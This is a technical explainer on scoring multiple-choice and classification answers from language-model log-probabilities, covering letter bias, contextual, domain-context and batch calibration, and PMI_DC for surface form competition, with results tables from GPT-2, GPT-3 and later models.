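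Using the smallest listed probability as the upper limit for an absent letter also requires a list of only the top-ranked tokens. OpenAI's reference allows for a sixth entry, and an absent letter could be more probable than that entry. If the list includes it, the limit has to come from the fifth-ranked token. The extra entry does not appear at temperature 0.

How much the choice of rule for absent answers matters depends on the statistic. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) had models rate statements with one of six digits and gave absent digits the smallest log-probability in a list of 20. Its authors repeated the calculation for five OpenAI models, giving absent digits almost no probability instead, and found a negligible difference in the aggregate results. This finding does not apply to single questions or to lists of five tokens,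 where the smallest listed probability can be much larger.

How often the answer letters are missing from the list depends largely on the prompt. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) had access to only the five most likely tokens from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For most questions, none of the five was an answer letter until the prompt included an instruction to respond with a single letter. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, used a list of 20 tokens from GPT-4o and consistently found the answer letters on it.

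With GPT-3, a researcher could also get the exact log-probability of a missing letter by scoring it (here, " D") through echo, which took one extra request per missing letter. After OpenAI stopped scoring echoed prompts, the list could provide only the limits above.

### Whether GPT-3 linked letters to options

Even a complete list of letter probabilities is a poor measure of a model's knowledge if the model doesn't connect each letter with the text beside it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* calls this ability symbol binding. In one of its examples, the question is which plants suit a greenhouse, and the options are pizza, lollipop and French beans. GPT-3 gave "A" the highest probability when A was pizza, and still did when the order was reversed and A was French beans.

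Robinson, Rytting and Wingate tested this by presenting a question with its options in every possible order (24 prompts for four options) and recording which option the model picked each time. The score, called the proportion of plurality agreement, is the share of orders in which the model picked its most frequent choice. If it picks iron in 18 of the 24 orders, the score is 75 percent. The score doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a model that always picks the same wrong option scores 100 percent.

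The stated random baseline is 25 percent. A model that always answers "A" gets exactly this score, because each option is labeled A in six of the 24 orders. A model that picked at random each time would score higher, roughly 35 percent, because one option would usually be chosen more often than the others by chance. A score near 25 percent is therefore a sign of a fixed preference for a letter or position.

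The researchers ran the test on 100 questions from OpenBookQA with seven models:

- GPT-3 davinci
- Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on computer code
- the curie and davinci sizes of InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions
- GPT-2
- CodeParrot, a version of GPT-2 trained on code
- Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a model from AI21 Labs with 178 billion weights

Codex and the davinci version of InstructGPT were far more consistent than the other models. GPT-3 scored about half as high, but above the slightly larger Jurassic-1. GPT-2, CodeParrot and the smaller InstructGPT scored close to 25 percent. Solved examples made the models more consistent, especially GPT-3.

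The same pattern appears in accuracy. In the next table, each cell gives the best of three string scores (unnormalised, per token, or divided by the answer's probability after "Answer: ") followed by the letter score, all with five solved examples:

| Dataset | GPT-3 | InstructGPT davinci | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 57.4% / 41.4% | 58.4% / 77.4% | 65.6% / 83.0% |
| StoryCloze | 76.4% / 70.8% | 82.4% / 97.6% | 84.0% / 97.4% |
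| RACE, middle school | 57.2% / 50.2% | 66.8% / 89.6% | 67.0% / 89.2% |

GPT-3 scored lower by letter than by string on all three datasets, while the other two models scored much higher by letter. On OpenBookQA, InstructGPT's string score is only 1 point above GPT-3's, but its letter score is 36 points higher. The further training probably improved the model's use of a printed list, which includes comparing the options as well as linking each one to its letter. If the training had mainly added knowledge of science, both scores should have risen.

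GPT-3's 43.9 percent on MMLU therefore probably understates its knowledge. The smaller models' results are even weaker evidence of a lack of knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues' repository for the test lists a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights at 43.2 percent, while the model of that size scored 24.9 percent when given only solved examples. Fine-tuning may also have added some facts, so the 18-point gap can't be attributed entirely to the format.

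Robinson, Rytting and Wingate compared the two methods on 20 datasets using Codex. Letter scoring was more accurate on all but four, by an average of 9.7 points when the prompt contained as many examples as would fit. The comparison gave string scoring an advantage, because for each dataset they used whichever version of its normalisation did best on the test questions. String scoring also needed 4.3 times as many API calls. On MMLU without examples, letter scoring reached 62.1 percent and string scoring 49.5 percent, and computing the string scores alone took more than a week.

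Three of the four exceptions, AG News, RiddleSense and Winogrande, tend to have short answers, often a single word, so differences in length and wording distort string scores less. To test the effect of wording, the researchers randomly changed the capitalisation of letters in the options. Codex's string scores fell by 12.4 points on average, and its letter scores by 1.3. Adding stray spaces lowered string scores by 10.3 points and letter scores by 0.5. Letter scoring depended much less on how an answer was written, but it required symbol binding.

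### Bias toward a letter or a position

A model may choose A more often because "A" is a common token, or because it tends to choose the first option. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) calls these token-level bias and positional bias. It moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models chose D less often. That experiment can't separate the two causes, because D always labelled the last option. Separating them would require printing the labels in a different order, for example with D first.

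Better symbol binding did not eliminate the problem. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) tested text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 on five sets of questions and found both notably sensitive to the order. Models favour different positions, so no fixed correction suits them all. *SCOPE* (2025), which proposes a way to offset such biases, reports that ChatGPT and LLaMA models most often chose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last.

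Average accuracy can hide the bias. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that favours A gains on some questions and loses on others. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, made it visible by running MMLU four times, with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, C and D. The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst run, in percentage points:

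| Model | Direct answer, no examples | Direct answer, five examples | Step-by-step reasoning, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but the evidence is mixed for direct answers, the condition closest to letter scoring. Qwen3-235B has a wider gap than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 has a wider gap than V3.2 when there are no examples. Asking for reasoning first helps more reliably in English, and models trained to reason at length were almost unaffected by position. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points with step-by-step prompting. Reasoning also puts the answer later in the text, so the first token's probabilities no longer show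 it.

Researchers can offset a model's bias toward certain answer letters by asking each question several times with the options in a different order each time. *PageRecall* (2026), a test of question answering over scientific papers, did this after its system chose D for 22 of 50 questions. A majority vote over three orders raised accuracy from 85.4 to 90.2 percent on a separate set of questions, but only two answers changed, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

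With log-probabilities, a researcher can add up each option's probability across different orderings of the options, instead of counting how often the model picks it. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate describe how Izacard and colleagues did this on MMLU with Atlas, a model that looks up documents before answering. Izacard's team rotated the options so that each appeared once beside every letter. For a four-option question, this takes four passes through the model, the same number as basic string scoring.

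## Contextual calibration against a prompt's built-in bias

A prompt can make some answers more likely whatever the test input is, and a preference for one answer letter or position is one example. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) measured this bias in GPT-3 and proposed a correction, contextual calibration, which needs only the probabilities that OpenAI's API returned. The name refers to setting an instrument, such as a weighing scale, to zero before use, not to calibration in the statistical sense, which is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

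### How much the order of examples mattered

One of the tests was SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews that the model must label Positive or Negative. Zhao and colleagues drew ten sets of four solved examples and tried all 24 orders of each set. Reordering the same four examples could move accuracy from 54.3 percent, near chance, to 93.4 percent, close to the best systems of the time. With only two examples, a negative review followed by a positive one gave 88.5 percent, and the reverse order gave 51.3 percent.

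These figures are for the smallest GPT-3 model in the study, which Zhao and colleagues list at 2.7 billion parameters. It was probably ada, whose size is uncertain. Larger models could be just as erratic on some datasets.

Adding examples to the prompt did not reliably improve accuracy either. On DBPedia, where the model sorts short articles into 14 topics, the small model's average accuracy fell from 36.0 percent with no examples to 25.9 percent with one. Even with 16 examples, accuracy still varied widely from one set of examples to another.

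### Three sources of bias

Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three tendencies. One is majority label bias, a tendency to repeat answers that are frequent in the prompt. They measured it on LAMA, a test of factual recall in which the model completes sentences such as "Khalid Karami was born in". With four solved examples in the prompt, 50.2 percent of the small model's answers repeated an answer from the examples, although the correct answer appeared in the examples in only 24.7 percent of cases. When the prompt had a single example, the model often repeated its label, which explains why one example could lower accuracy.

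Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers that appear near the end of the prompt. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90 percent of the test reviews Negative, although half of them were positive.

The third tendency, common token bias, is a preference for words that were frequent in the training data. On DBPedia, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the test set contained equal numbers of both. Across the 14 labels, a label's frequency on the web had a correlation of 0.67 with how often GPT-3 predicted it.

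Word frequency may not be the cause, though. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, studied five open models with 8 to 9 billion weights that often gave nearly every input the same label. In 14 of these cases, one label word was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other, but the model favored the more frequent word in only seven. The models did have biases of their own, since in 33 of 45 cases the word that dominated was already ahead when the prompt contained no examples.

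Together, the three biases usually caused a simple shift in GPT-3's output probabilities. With one SST-2 prompt, the model gave many negative reviews a probability of Positive above the usual 50 percent threshold. A threshold of 68 percent would have given 94 percent accuracy, but finding it requires labelled data, and someone with only four labelled examples has none left over for this.

### Deriving the correction

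Contextual calibration starts from a standard way of adjusting a classifier's output:

q = softmax(W p + b)

Here p holds the label probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, W is a matrix, b is a vector of constants, and q holds the adjusted probabilities. Zhao and colleagues use only a diagonal W, which multiplies each label's probability by its own factor. A full matrix over GPT-3's vocabulary would have about 2.5 billion entries. In their lecture slides *Calibration of prompting LLMs*, Yen and Murahari (2022) add that a diagonal matrix is enough for a simple shift in the output.

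To choose W and b without labelled data, the researcher puts a content-free input such as "N/A" where the test input would go and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The method assumes that an unbiased model would give every label the same probability for such an input. If p_cf stands for the probabilities the model actually gives, the correction is

W = diag(p_cf)^−1, b = 0

With these values W p_cf equals 1 for every label, so the content-free input no longer favours any of them. For a real input, the corrected score of label i is

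s_i = p_i / p_cf,i

and the label with the highest score is the prediction. The softmax can be left out at this stage, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

In the example that Zhao and colleagues use, the prompt contains one negative and one positive review, and GPT-3 scores "N/A" as 61.8 percent Positive. Suppose it then scores a real review as 60 percent Positive:

| | Positive | Negative |
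|---|---|---|
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Factor in W | 1.618 | 2.618 |
| Probability for the review | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Corrected score | 0.971 | 1.047 |

The prediction changes to Negative because the model assigns Positive a slightly lower probability for the review than for "N/A". With two labels, the correction is equivalent to raising the threshold for Positive from 50 to 61.8 percent.

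The corrected scores rank the labels, but the softmax turns them into poor probabilities. If the model assigns a 100 percent probability to a review being positive, the corrected scores are 1.618 and 0, which the softmax converts to 83 and 17 percent. A researcher who wants corrected probabilities would get better ones by dividing each score by the sum of the scores.

p_cf must be measured again whenever the examples, their order or the template change. OpenAI's own evaluation of GPT-3 had also divided each answer's probability by a reference probability on three datasets, a step that PMI_DC later developed. But OpenAI's reference prompt was only "Answer: " and left out the solved examples, so it could not be used to measure any bias that came from them.

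### Why the correction uses probabilities

Researchers normally apply this kind of adjustment to logits. Zhao and colleagues applied it to probabilities because the API didn't return logits, which Yen and Murahari note would have been the more natural choice.

Having only log-probabilities, rather than logits, does not change which label this correction picks. The logarithm of the corrected score is log p_i − log p_cf,i, and using logits instead would shift every label's score by the same amount. The shift would matter only for an adjustment that multiplied each label's logit by a different factor.

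In a footnote, Zhao and colleagues describe an alternative that subtracts p_cf from p instead of dividing by it. They found it more accurate when the answer could be any token, while division worked better for classification. (The footnote sets W to zero, which would discard the test input altogether. The released code uses the identity matrix, which is surely what they meant.)

With two labels whose probabilities add up to 1, division and subtraction put the threshold in the same place. They can disagree when there are thousands of candidates. Suppose one token's probability rises from one in a million after "N/A" to one in ten thousand after the real input, while another's rises from 1 percent to 50 percent. Division gives them scores of 100 and 50, so the first token ranks higher even though it is still very unlikely. Subtraction gives them about 0.0001 and 0.49, so the second ranks higher.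 This is probably why subtraction did better on open vocabularies.

### The fact-retrieval code

On LAMA any token could be the answer, so the researchers needed content-free probabilities for many tokens that would not appear in the top-token list. The code they released gets these probabilities through echo. For each of 41 relations, such as place of birth, it works as follows:

1. It sends up to 300 test prompts and collects the candidates for the next token, keeping at most 100 from each top-token list.
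2. It merges the candidates from all the prompts into one set.
3. It replaces the subject of the sentence with a placeholder, as in "N/A was born in", and appends one candidate. It does this for every candidate with each of three placeholders.
4. It scores these texts through echo and reads the log-probability of the last token, which is the candidate.
5. For each test prompt, it rescales the original and the content-free probabilities of the listed candidates so that each set adds up to 1. It then subtracts the second from the first and takes the largest result.

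The API can split a candidate into different tokens when it is part of a longer text. The code may then not find the candidate in the table of content-free probabilities. The code counts these failures and prints a warning if they exceed 1 percent.

Zhao and colleagues describe the extra computation as trivial, which is true for classification because three short requests per prompt are enough. Fact retrieval through the API took much more computation. If the lists for one relation contained 1,000 different candidates, the three placeholders would require scoring 3,000 texts, ten times the number of test questions.

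The code, which the team refactored after the experiments, also differs from the paper in several ways. The paper's placeholders are "N/A", "[MASK]" and the empty string, but the code uses the word "BLANK" instead of the empty string. It takes the smallest of the three probabilities instead of averaging them, and it subtracts, as in the footnote, instead of dividing, as in the main text. It also draws different training examples from those used for the published tables, so, according to its instructions, the results will differ slightly but show the same trends.

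Tokens missing from the list can do more harm here than in letter scoring, where the most probable listed letter is always the answer. Suppose a label has a probability of 0.60 for the test input and 0.30 for "N/A", which gives it a corrected score of 2. Another label might be missing from the list because its probability is only 0.01, but if its probability for "N/A" is 0.001, its corrected score is 10 and it should be chosen. A program that sets absent labels to zero would never choose it. The echo option, while it worked, could supply both probabilities for the missing label.

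### Results on GPT-3 and GPT-2

Zhao and colleagues tested the correction on six classification datasets, LAMA and four tasks that involve extracting a phrase from a sentence. They used zero, one, four or eight solved examples, and stopped at eight because longer prompts cost too much. For each setting with examples, they averaged over five random sets. These are some of the results for the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights:

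| Dataset | Solved examples | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 0 | 43.9% | 73.9% |
| AGNews | 4 | 61.0% | 85.9% |
| DBPedia (article topics) | 0 | 22.0% | 59.7% |
| TREC (question types) | 1 | 57.7% | 75.7% |
| LAMA (facts) | 0 | 23.5% | 30.1% |
| LAMA | 8 | 63.8% | 63.6% |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 0 | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| RTE | 8 | 66.2% | 65.5% |
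| SST-2 (film reviews) | 8 | 95.6% | 95.3% |

The correction helped most on datasets with several classes and did little where GPT-3 was already accurate. Accuracy on RTE did not improve without examples and fell slightly with eight. The correction also made many results less dependent on the choice of examples. On AGNews with four examples, the standard deviation of accuracy across the five sets of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3.

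The abstract of *Calibrate Before Use* gives the largest gain from calibration as 30.0 points, but the paper's revised text from June 2021 reports gains on DBPedia of 37.7 points without examples and 35.7 points for the small model with one example. The abstract that Zhao and colleagues published in the conference proceedings still has 30.0. That number matches the AGNews result without examples, as does another headline figure, a lead of up to 19.3 points for the corrected small model over the uncorrected large one. On the dataset CB, that lead is 19.6 points. Zhao and colleagues probably took both maxima from AGNews and overlooked larger values elsewhere in their table.

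The tables may also contain copying errors. The LAMA results for GPT-2 and the small GPT-3 model match in every average and standard deviation. Two different models are unlikely to produce identical results, so one of the two rows is unreliable.

The clearest failure of calibration also occurred with GPT-2. Without examples, calibration lowered accuracy from 64.3 to 58.3 percent on DBPedia and from 44.6 to 17.9 percent on CB, where the model classifies a passage as supporting a statement, contradicting it or doing neither. With four or eight examples, calibration improved accuracy on both.

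### Does a placeholder reveal the bias on real inputs?

Contextual calibration works only if the model leans the same way on "N/A" as it does on real text. Zhao and colleagues tested this indirectly by trying different placeholders on SST-2 with one example and AGNews with none:

| Content-free input | SST-2 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.5% | 48.5% |
| "the" | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| Empty string | 72.9% | 64.7% |
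| "N/A" | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| "abc" | 77.5% | 57.3% |
| "N/A", "[MASK]" and empty string, averaged | 79.0% | 66.5% |
| "the man." | 79.4% | 62.0% |

Every placeholder improved accuracy over the uncorrected model, so each captured part of the bias. They did not all measure the same thing, however, since accuracy on SST-2 varied by 10 points between them. Zhao and colleagues chose the average of three placeholders because it did best on AGNews, then used it throughout. Because this choice relied on AGNews labels, the scores on that dataset are slightly inflated.

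Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found a bias that neutral placeholders cannot reveal. They gave GPT-J, an open model, random English words as input in a hate-speech task, and it favoured neither label. When they drew the random words from the tweets in the dataset, the model gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. The subject matter of the texts alone pushed it toward one label, an effect they call domain-label bias.

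Their remedy, domain-context calibration, replaces "N/A" with a random sequence of words from the unlabelled test texts, of the same length as an average text. It averages the label probabilities over 20 such sequences and divides by the result. On three tweet datasets (hate speech, irony and offensive language), GPT-3 had these average macro-F1 scores, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives each class equal weight:

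| Solved examples | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| 16 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 63.1 |

Fei and colleagues chose these datasets because domain-label bias was high on them, which put contextual calibration at a disadvantage. But a loss of 15 points without examples is still a serious failure. When the prompt included task instructions, contextual calibration also lowered the score of text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, from 64.1 to 56.7, while domain-context calibration raised it to 68.1.

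"N/A" is not neutral either. In sentiment tests on GPT-J, correcting with "N/A" made the model slightly more inclined toward the positive label than it was before correction, and using a longer string of "N/A"s increased this bias. Correcting with random English words did not have this effect.

Pairs of texts cause a different problem. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) studied QNLI, in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both texts, they are identical, so the model tends to conclude that they match, and the correction then penalises that label on real pairs. Contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, from 81.2 to 56.9 percent. Domain-context calibration, which uses random words from the dataset instead of "N/A", reached only 65.6 percent. The same mechanism may explain GPT-2's failure on CB,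 which also involves pairs of texts.

### Estimating the bias from real inputs

Two later methods don't use placeholders. Han, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, run the prompt on a set of unlabelled examples and record each label's log-probability. They fit one bell-shaped cluster per class to these numbers and match each cluster to a label by its average log-probabilities. A new input gets the label of the cluster it fits best. Across nine datasets and five open models, this method beat the uncorrected models by 13 points on average and contextual calibration by 6.

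Han and colleagues' results also show that contextual calibration can have unpredictable effects on a single dataset. With Bloom, an open model about the size of GPT-3, calibration lowered accuracy on TREC from 59.0 to 41.0 percent when the prompt contained no examples, but raised it from 48.9 to 73.9 percent when the prompt contained eight.

Batch calibration, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, is simpler. It averages each label's log-probability over a batch of M real test inputs and subtracts that average:

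score_i(x) = log p_i(x) − (1/M) Σ_j log p_i(x_j)

The method needs no extra requests, because the researcher has to send the test inputs anyway. Zhou and colleagues compared it with the earlier methods on 13 tasks, using one solved example per class:

| Method | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Contextual calibration | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Domain-context calibration | 65.0% | 76.9% |
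| Prototypical calibration | 67.7% | 76.1% |
| Batch calibration | 74.4% | 81.1% |

Contextual calibration made the smaller model worse on average and the larger one better. Many of the 13 tasks involve pairs of texts, where placeholders do badly, while Zhao and colleagues had used mostly single texts. Prototypical calibration's accuracy varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.7 points across different examples on QNLI with the smaller model. It also needed more than 500 unlabelled inputs to become stable, while batch calibration did well with about ten.

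Batch calibration assumes that the average input should favour no label. This suits a benchmark with equal classes but can fail on uneven data. For example, suppose 90 of 100 messages are harmless and 10 are spam. A model gives the harmless messages log-odds spread evenly between 1 and 3 in favour of "harmless", and gives each spam message −2. Without correction, it labels every message correctly. The average is 1.6, so after batch calibration the model labels every message below 1.6 as spam, including about 27 harmless ones.

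### Where placeholders fail in recent models

Guo and Yuan's October 2026 experiments show when a placeholder is good enough. They used two classification datasets with 20 pairs of label words, some unrelated to the task, such as "circle" and "square". Half the test inputs belonged to each class. With eight solved examples, 45 of the 86 combinations of model and label pair collapsed, meaning the model gave at least 80 percent of the inputs the same label.

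Contextual calibration and domain-context calibration each restored the balance in 16 of the 45 cases. Batch calibration restored it in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. Batch calibration benefited from the equal class sizes, but the result also shows that a single shift per prompt was enough to remove the imbalance. The placeholders failed because they gave the wrong size for that shift.

Guo and Yuan measured the error by dividing the placeholder's log-odds between the two labels by the average log-odds for real inputs. Suppose the log-odds in favour of "circle" average 4 for real inputs and are 2 for the placeholder. The ratio is 0.5, and subtracting 2 still leaves the average input with an 88 percent probability of "circle". Among the 38 most severe cases, contextual calibration repaired none of the 18 with a ratio below 0.55 and four of the five with a ratio of at least 0.8. In all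 38, the placeholder's log-odds had the same sign as the average for real inputs.

Three of the five models were diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Contextual calibration repaired only 6 of their 26 collapsed cases. It repaired 10 of 19 for the other two models, which write from left to right, as GPT-3 does, so that result is a better guide to how the method would perform on the GPT-3 API.

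Adding examples could also undo the correction. With the labels "positive" and "negative", the correction kept one diffusion model's predictions balanced with up to 16 solved examples, but by 24 the model was again labelling everything positive. The examples had added a bias that affected real inputs but did not show up on the placeholder.

Labels with several tokens pose another problem. *Calibrate Before Use* corrects only the first token of an answer, and *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that later methods also focus on single-token labels. It proposes a correction that accounts for the whole label. Guo and Yuan tried length-normalised scoring of whole labels on 15 collapsed cases, but it repaired none.

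Newer methods are still often compared with contextual calibration. *RBCorr* (2026) tests its own correction for response bias against it, using the same three placeholders as Zhao and colleagues. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) applies contextual calibration to rating scales, with the labels listed in their natural order and in reverse. It uses a separate "N/A" prompt for each order because reversing the list can change the bias.

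## Surface form competition and the correction for it

The most probable option can be wrong because the prompt biases the model toward certain labels. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described another reason, which affects answers written out as phrases. A language model spreads its probability over every string that could come next, and several of those strings may express the same idea. A listed answer gets only the probability of its exact wording.

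The paper's main example comes from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The question is "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?", and the options are coffee cup, whirlpool bath, cup and puddle. A person picks the whirlpool bath. A model that hasn't seen the options is more likely to write "bathtub", which is a good answer but isn't listed. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so any probability the model gives to "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath".

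Holtzman and colleagues use the term "surface form competition" for the way strings with the same meaning split probability between them, which can lead string scoring to pick the wrong answer. Suppose the model gives 60 percent to strings that mean some kind of bath and 1 percent to strings that mean a puddle. If the exact words "whirlpool bath" get only 0.09 percent and "puddle" gets 0.25 percent, string scoring picks the puddle. In another of their examples, GPT-3 correctly scores "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but scores "Canada" higher when "U.S. of A." replaces "USA".

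### Two echoed requests and a subtraction

The proposed remedy is to measure how much the question raises an option's probability, instead of how high that probability is. Information theory has a standard quantity for this, pointwise mutual information, which compares the probability of y given x with the probability of y alone. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave wildly varying estimates of the probability of an answer alone, partly because many answers are extremely rare in web text. They therefore put a short generic phrase, the domain premise, in front of the answer. The result is domain conditional pointwise mutual information, or PMI_DC:

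PMI_DC(x, y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x_domain)

Here x is the full question and x_domain is usually just its ending. Each term is an ordinary string score, so for an answer with tokens y_1 to y_m the formula becomes

PMI_DC(x, y) = Σ_j log p(y_j | x, y_1, …, y_{j−1}) − Σ_j log p(y_j | x_domain, y_1, …, y_{j−1})

For CommonsenseQA the domain premise was "? the answer is:". With the GPT-3 API, a researcher could get both sums for one option by scoring these two texts through echo:

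```
A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use? the answer is: whirlpool bath

? the answer is: whirlpool bath
```

Only the tokens of " whirlpool bath" count toward the sums. The generic phrase was also a practical workaround, because the API returned no log-probability for the first token of a text and didn't accept empty prompts.

With invented numbers, the four options could come out like this:

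| Option | Sum after the question | Sum after "? the answer is:" | PMI_DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| whirlpool bath | −7.0 | −15.0 | 8.0 |
| puddle | −6.0 | −10.5 | 4.5 |
| coffee cup | −9.5 | −12.0 | 2.5 |
| cup | −8.0 | −9.0 | 1.0 |

The summed score ranks "puddle" first. But "whirlpool bath" is about 3,000 times as likely after the question as after the generic phrase, and "puddle" only 90 times, so PMI_DC ranks "whirlpool bath" first. "Cup" has a higher summed score than "coffee cup" but a lower PMI_DC, because it is a common word and the question barely raises its probability.

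OpenAI's researchers had used a similar ratio on only three datasets. Holtzman and colleagues tailored the phrase to each task and applied their ratio to every dataset they tested.

A little algebra shows when the subtraction removes the competition. Let C stand for all the strings that express the same idea as y, and s for the share of their probability that goes to the exact wording y. Then P(y | x) = s · P(C | x). If the share is the same after the question as after the generic phrase, it cancels:

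P(y | x) / P(y | x_domain) = P(C | x) / P(C | x_domain)

The score then no longer depends on how rare the wording is, but it measures the relative increase in the idea's probability rather than the probability itself. Suppose a question raises "water" from 5 to 40 percent and "mercury" from 0.01 to 1 percent. PMI_DC ranks mercury higher, although the model gives water 40 times the probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson et al., 2023) describes this as a new competition, in which different questions compete for the same answer. An option that has a high probability as the answer to many questions gets an artificially low score.

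### Which rule won on which dataset

Holtzman and colleagues compared four scoring rules on 16 splits of 13 datasets, with no solved examples in the prompts. The rules were the summed log-probability, the average log-probability per token, PMI_DC, and a baseline that ignored the question and scored each answer only by its probability after the generic phrase. They ran four sizes of GPT-2, from 125 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on their own hardware, and queried four GPT-3 models, which they list at 2.7 to 175 billion parameters, through OpenAI's API. For five datasets they also copied the published results for contextual calibration.

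These are some of the accuracies for the largest GPT-3, with the score from random guessing for comparison:

| Dataset | Guessing | Question ignored | Summed | Averaged | PMI_DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 16.3% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 22.6% | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| RACE, middle school | 25% | 22.5% | 55.7% | 56.4% | 55.7% |
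| StoryCloze | 50% | 51.9% | 79.3% | 83.1% | 84.0% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 50% | 56.0% | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

PMI_DC scores nearly 25 points higher than the summed score on OpenBookQA, but 10 points lower on ARC-Easy, and it scores almost 24 points below the averaged score on HellaSwag. Over all 16 splits, the mean accuracy is 56.8 percent for the summed score, 57.0 for the averaged score and 60.8 for PMI_DC. In the full results for this model, PMI_DC is the best rule on 11 of the 16 splits, though the paper's summary gives 62.5 percent, which would be 10. Holtzman and colleagues claim only that PMI_DC is likely to do better on a new dataset, and the figures support that.

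PMI_DC helped less when the prompt included solved examples. On CommonsenseQA, it raised the accuracy of the 6.7-billion-parameter model from 40.0 to 50.3 percent without examples, but only from 52.3 to 56.5 percent with four. Examples show the model what kind of phrase counts as an answer, which leaves less for PMI_DC to correct.

The comparison with contextual calibration is less informative than it looks. On SST-2, the film-review test, the results were:

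| Model | Summed | PMI_DC | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion weights | 84.0% | 87.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 53.7% | 72.3% | 71.4% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 63.6% | 71.4% | 75.8% |

For the largest model, contextual calibration was more accurate on SST-2, and PMI_DC was more accurate on the other four shared datasets, by less than 2 points on three of them. But the calibrated scores came from a paper that used different prompts, and the prompts affected accuracy more than the corrections did. On AGNews, the largest GPT-3 model's uncorrected accuracy was 43.9 percent in the calibration experiments. With Holtzman and colleagues' prompt it was 75.4 percent, higher than either corrected score.

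"Surface Form Competition" tested PMI_DC on SST-2 with the 15 prompts from the calibration paper. PMI_DC had the higher mean accuracy for every model, but for the largest GPT-3 the mean rose only from 72.5 to 74.8 percent, while the standard deviation across prompts was 14 to 16 points.

### Turning the question around

A correction can improve accuracy even if surface form competition wasn't the problem. Holtzman and colleagues tried to test whether it was by using COPA, a dataset in which each item gives an event and two possible causes or effects. One item begins "The bar closed because", and the options are "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" the higher probability, although bars normally close at a fixed hour.

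They then swapped the two halves and scored the same ending, "the bar closed", once after "It was crowded so" and once after "It was 3 AM so". With only one string to score, different wordings of the answer no longer compete. In the original version, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and the equally good "it was 3:30AM" about −20, a 55-fold difference in probability. In the reversed version, the ending had a log-probability of about −12 after either wording of the time.

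The reversed test also has a theoretical link to PMI_DC. By Bayes' rule,

P(y | x) / P(y) = P(x | y) / P(x)

and P(x) is the same for every option. Ranking options by PMI_DC should therefore be equivalent to ranking them by how likely each makes the question, which the reversed test measures directly. This holds exactly for true probabilities, but a model's estimates in the two directions need not agree.

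The GPT-3 results were:

| Model | Original, summed | Original, PMI_DC | Reversed, any rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion weights | 68.4% | 74.4% | 68.4% |
| 6.7 billion | 75.8% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| 13 billion | 79.2% | 84.2% | 79.0% |
| 175 billion | 85.2% | 89.2% | 83.6% |

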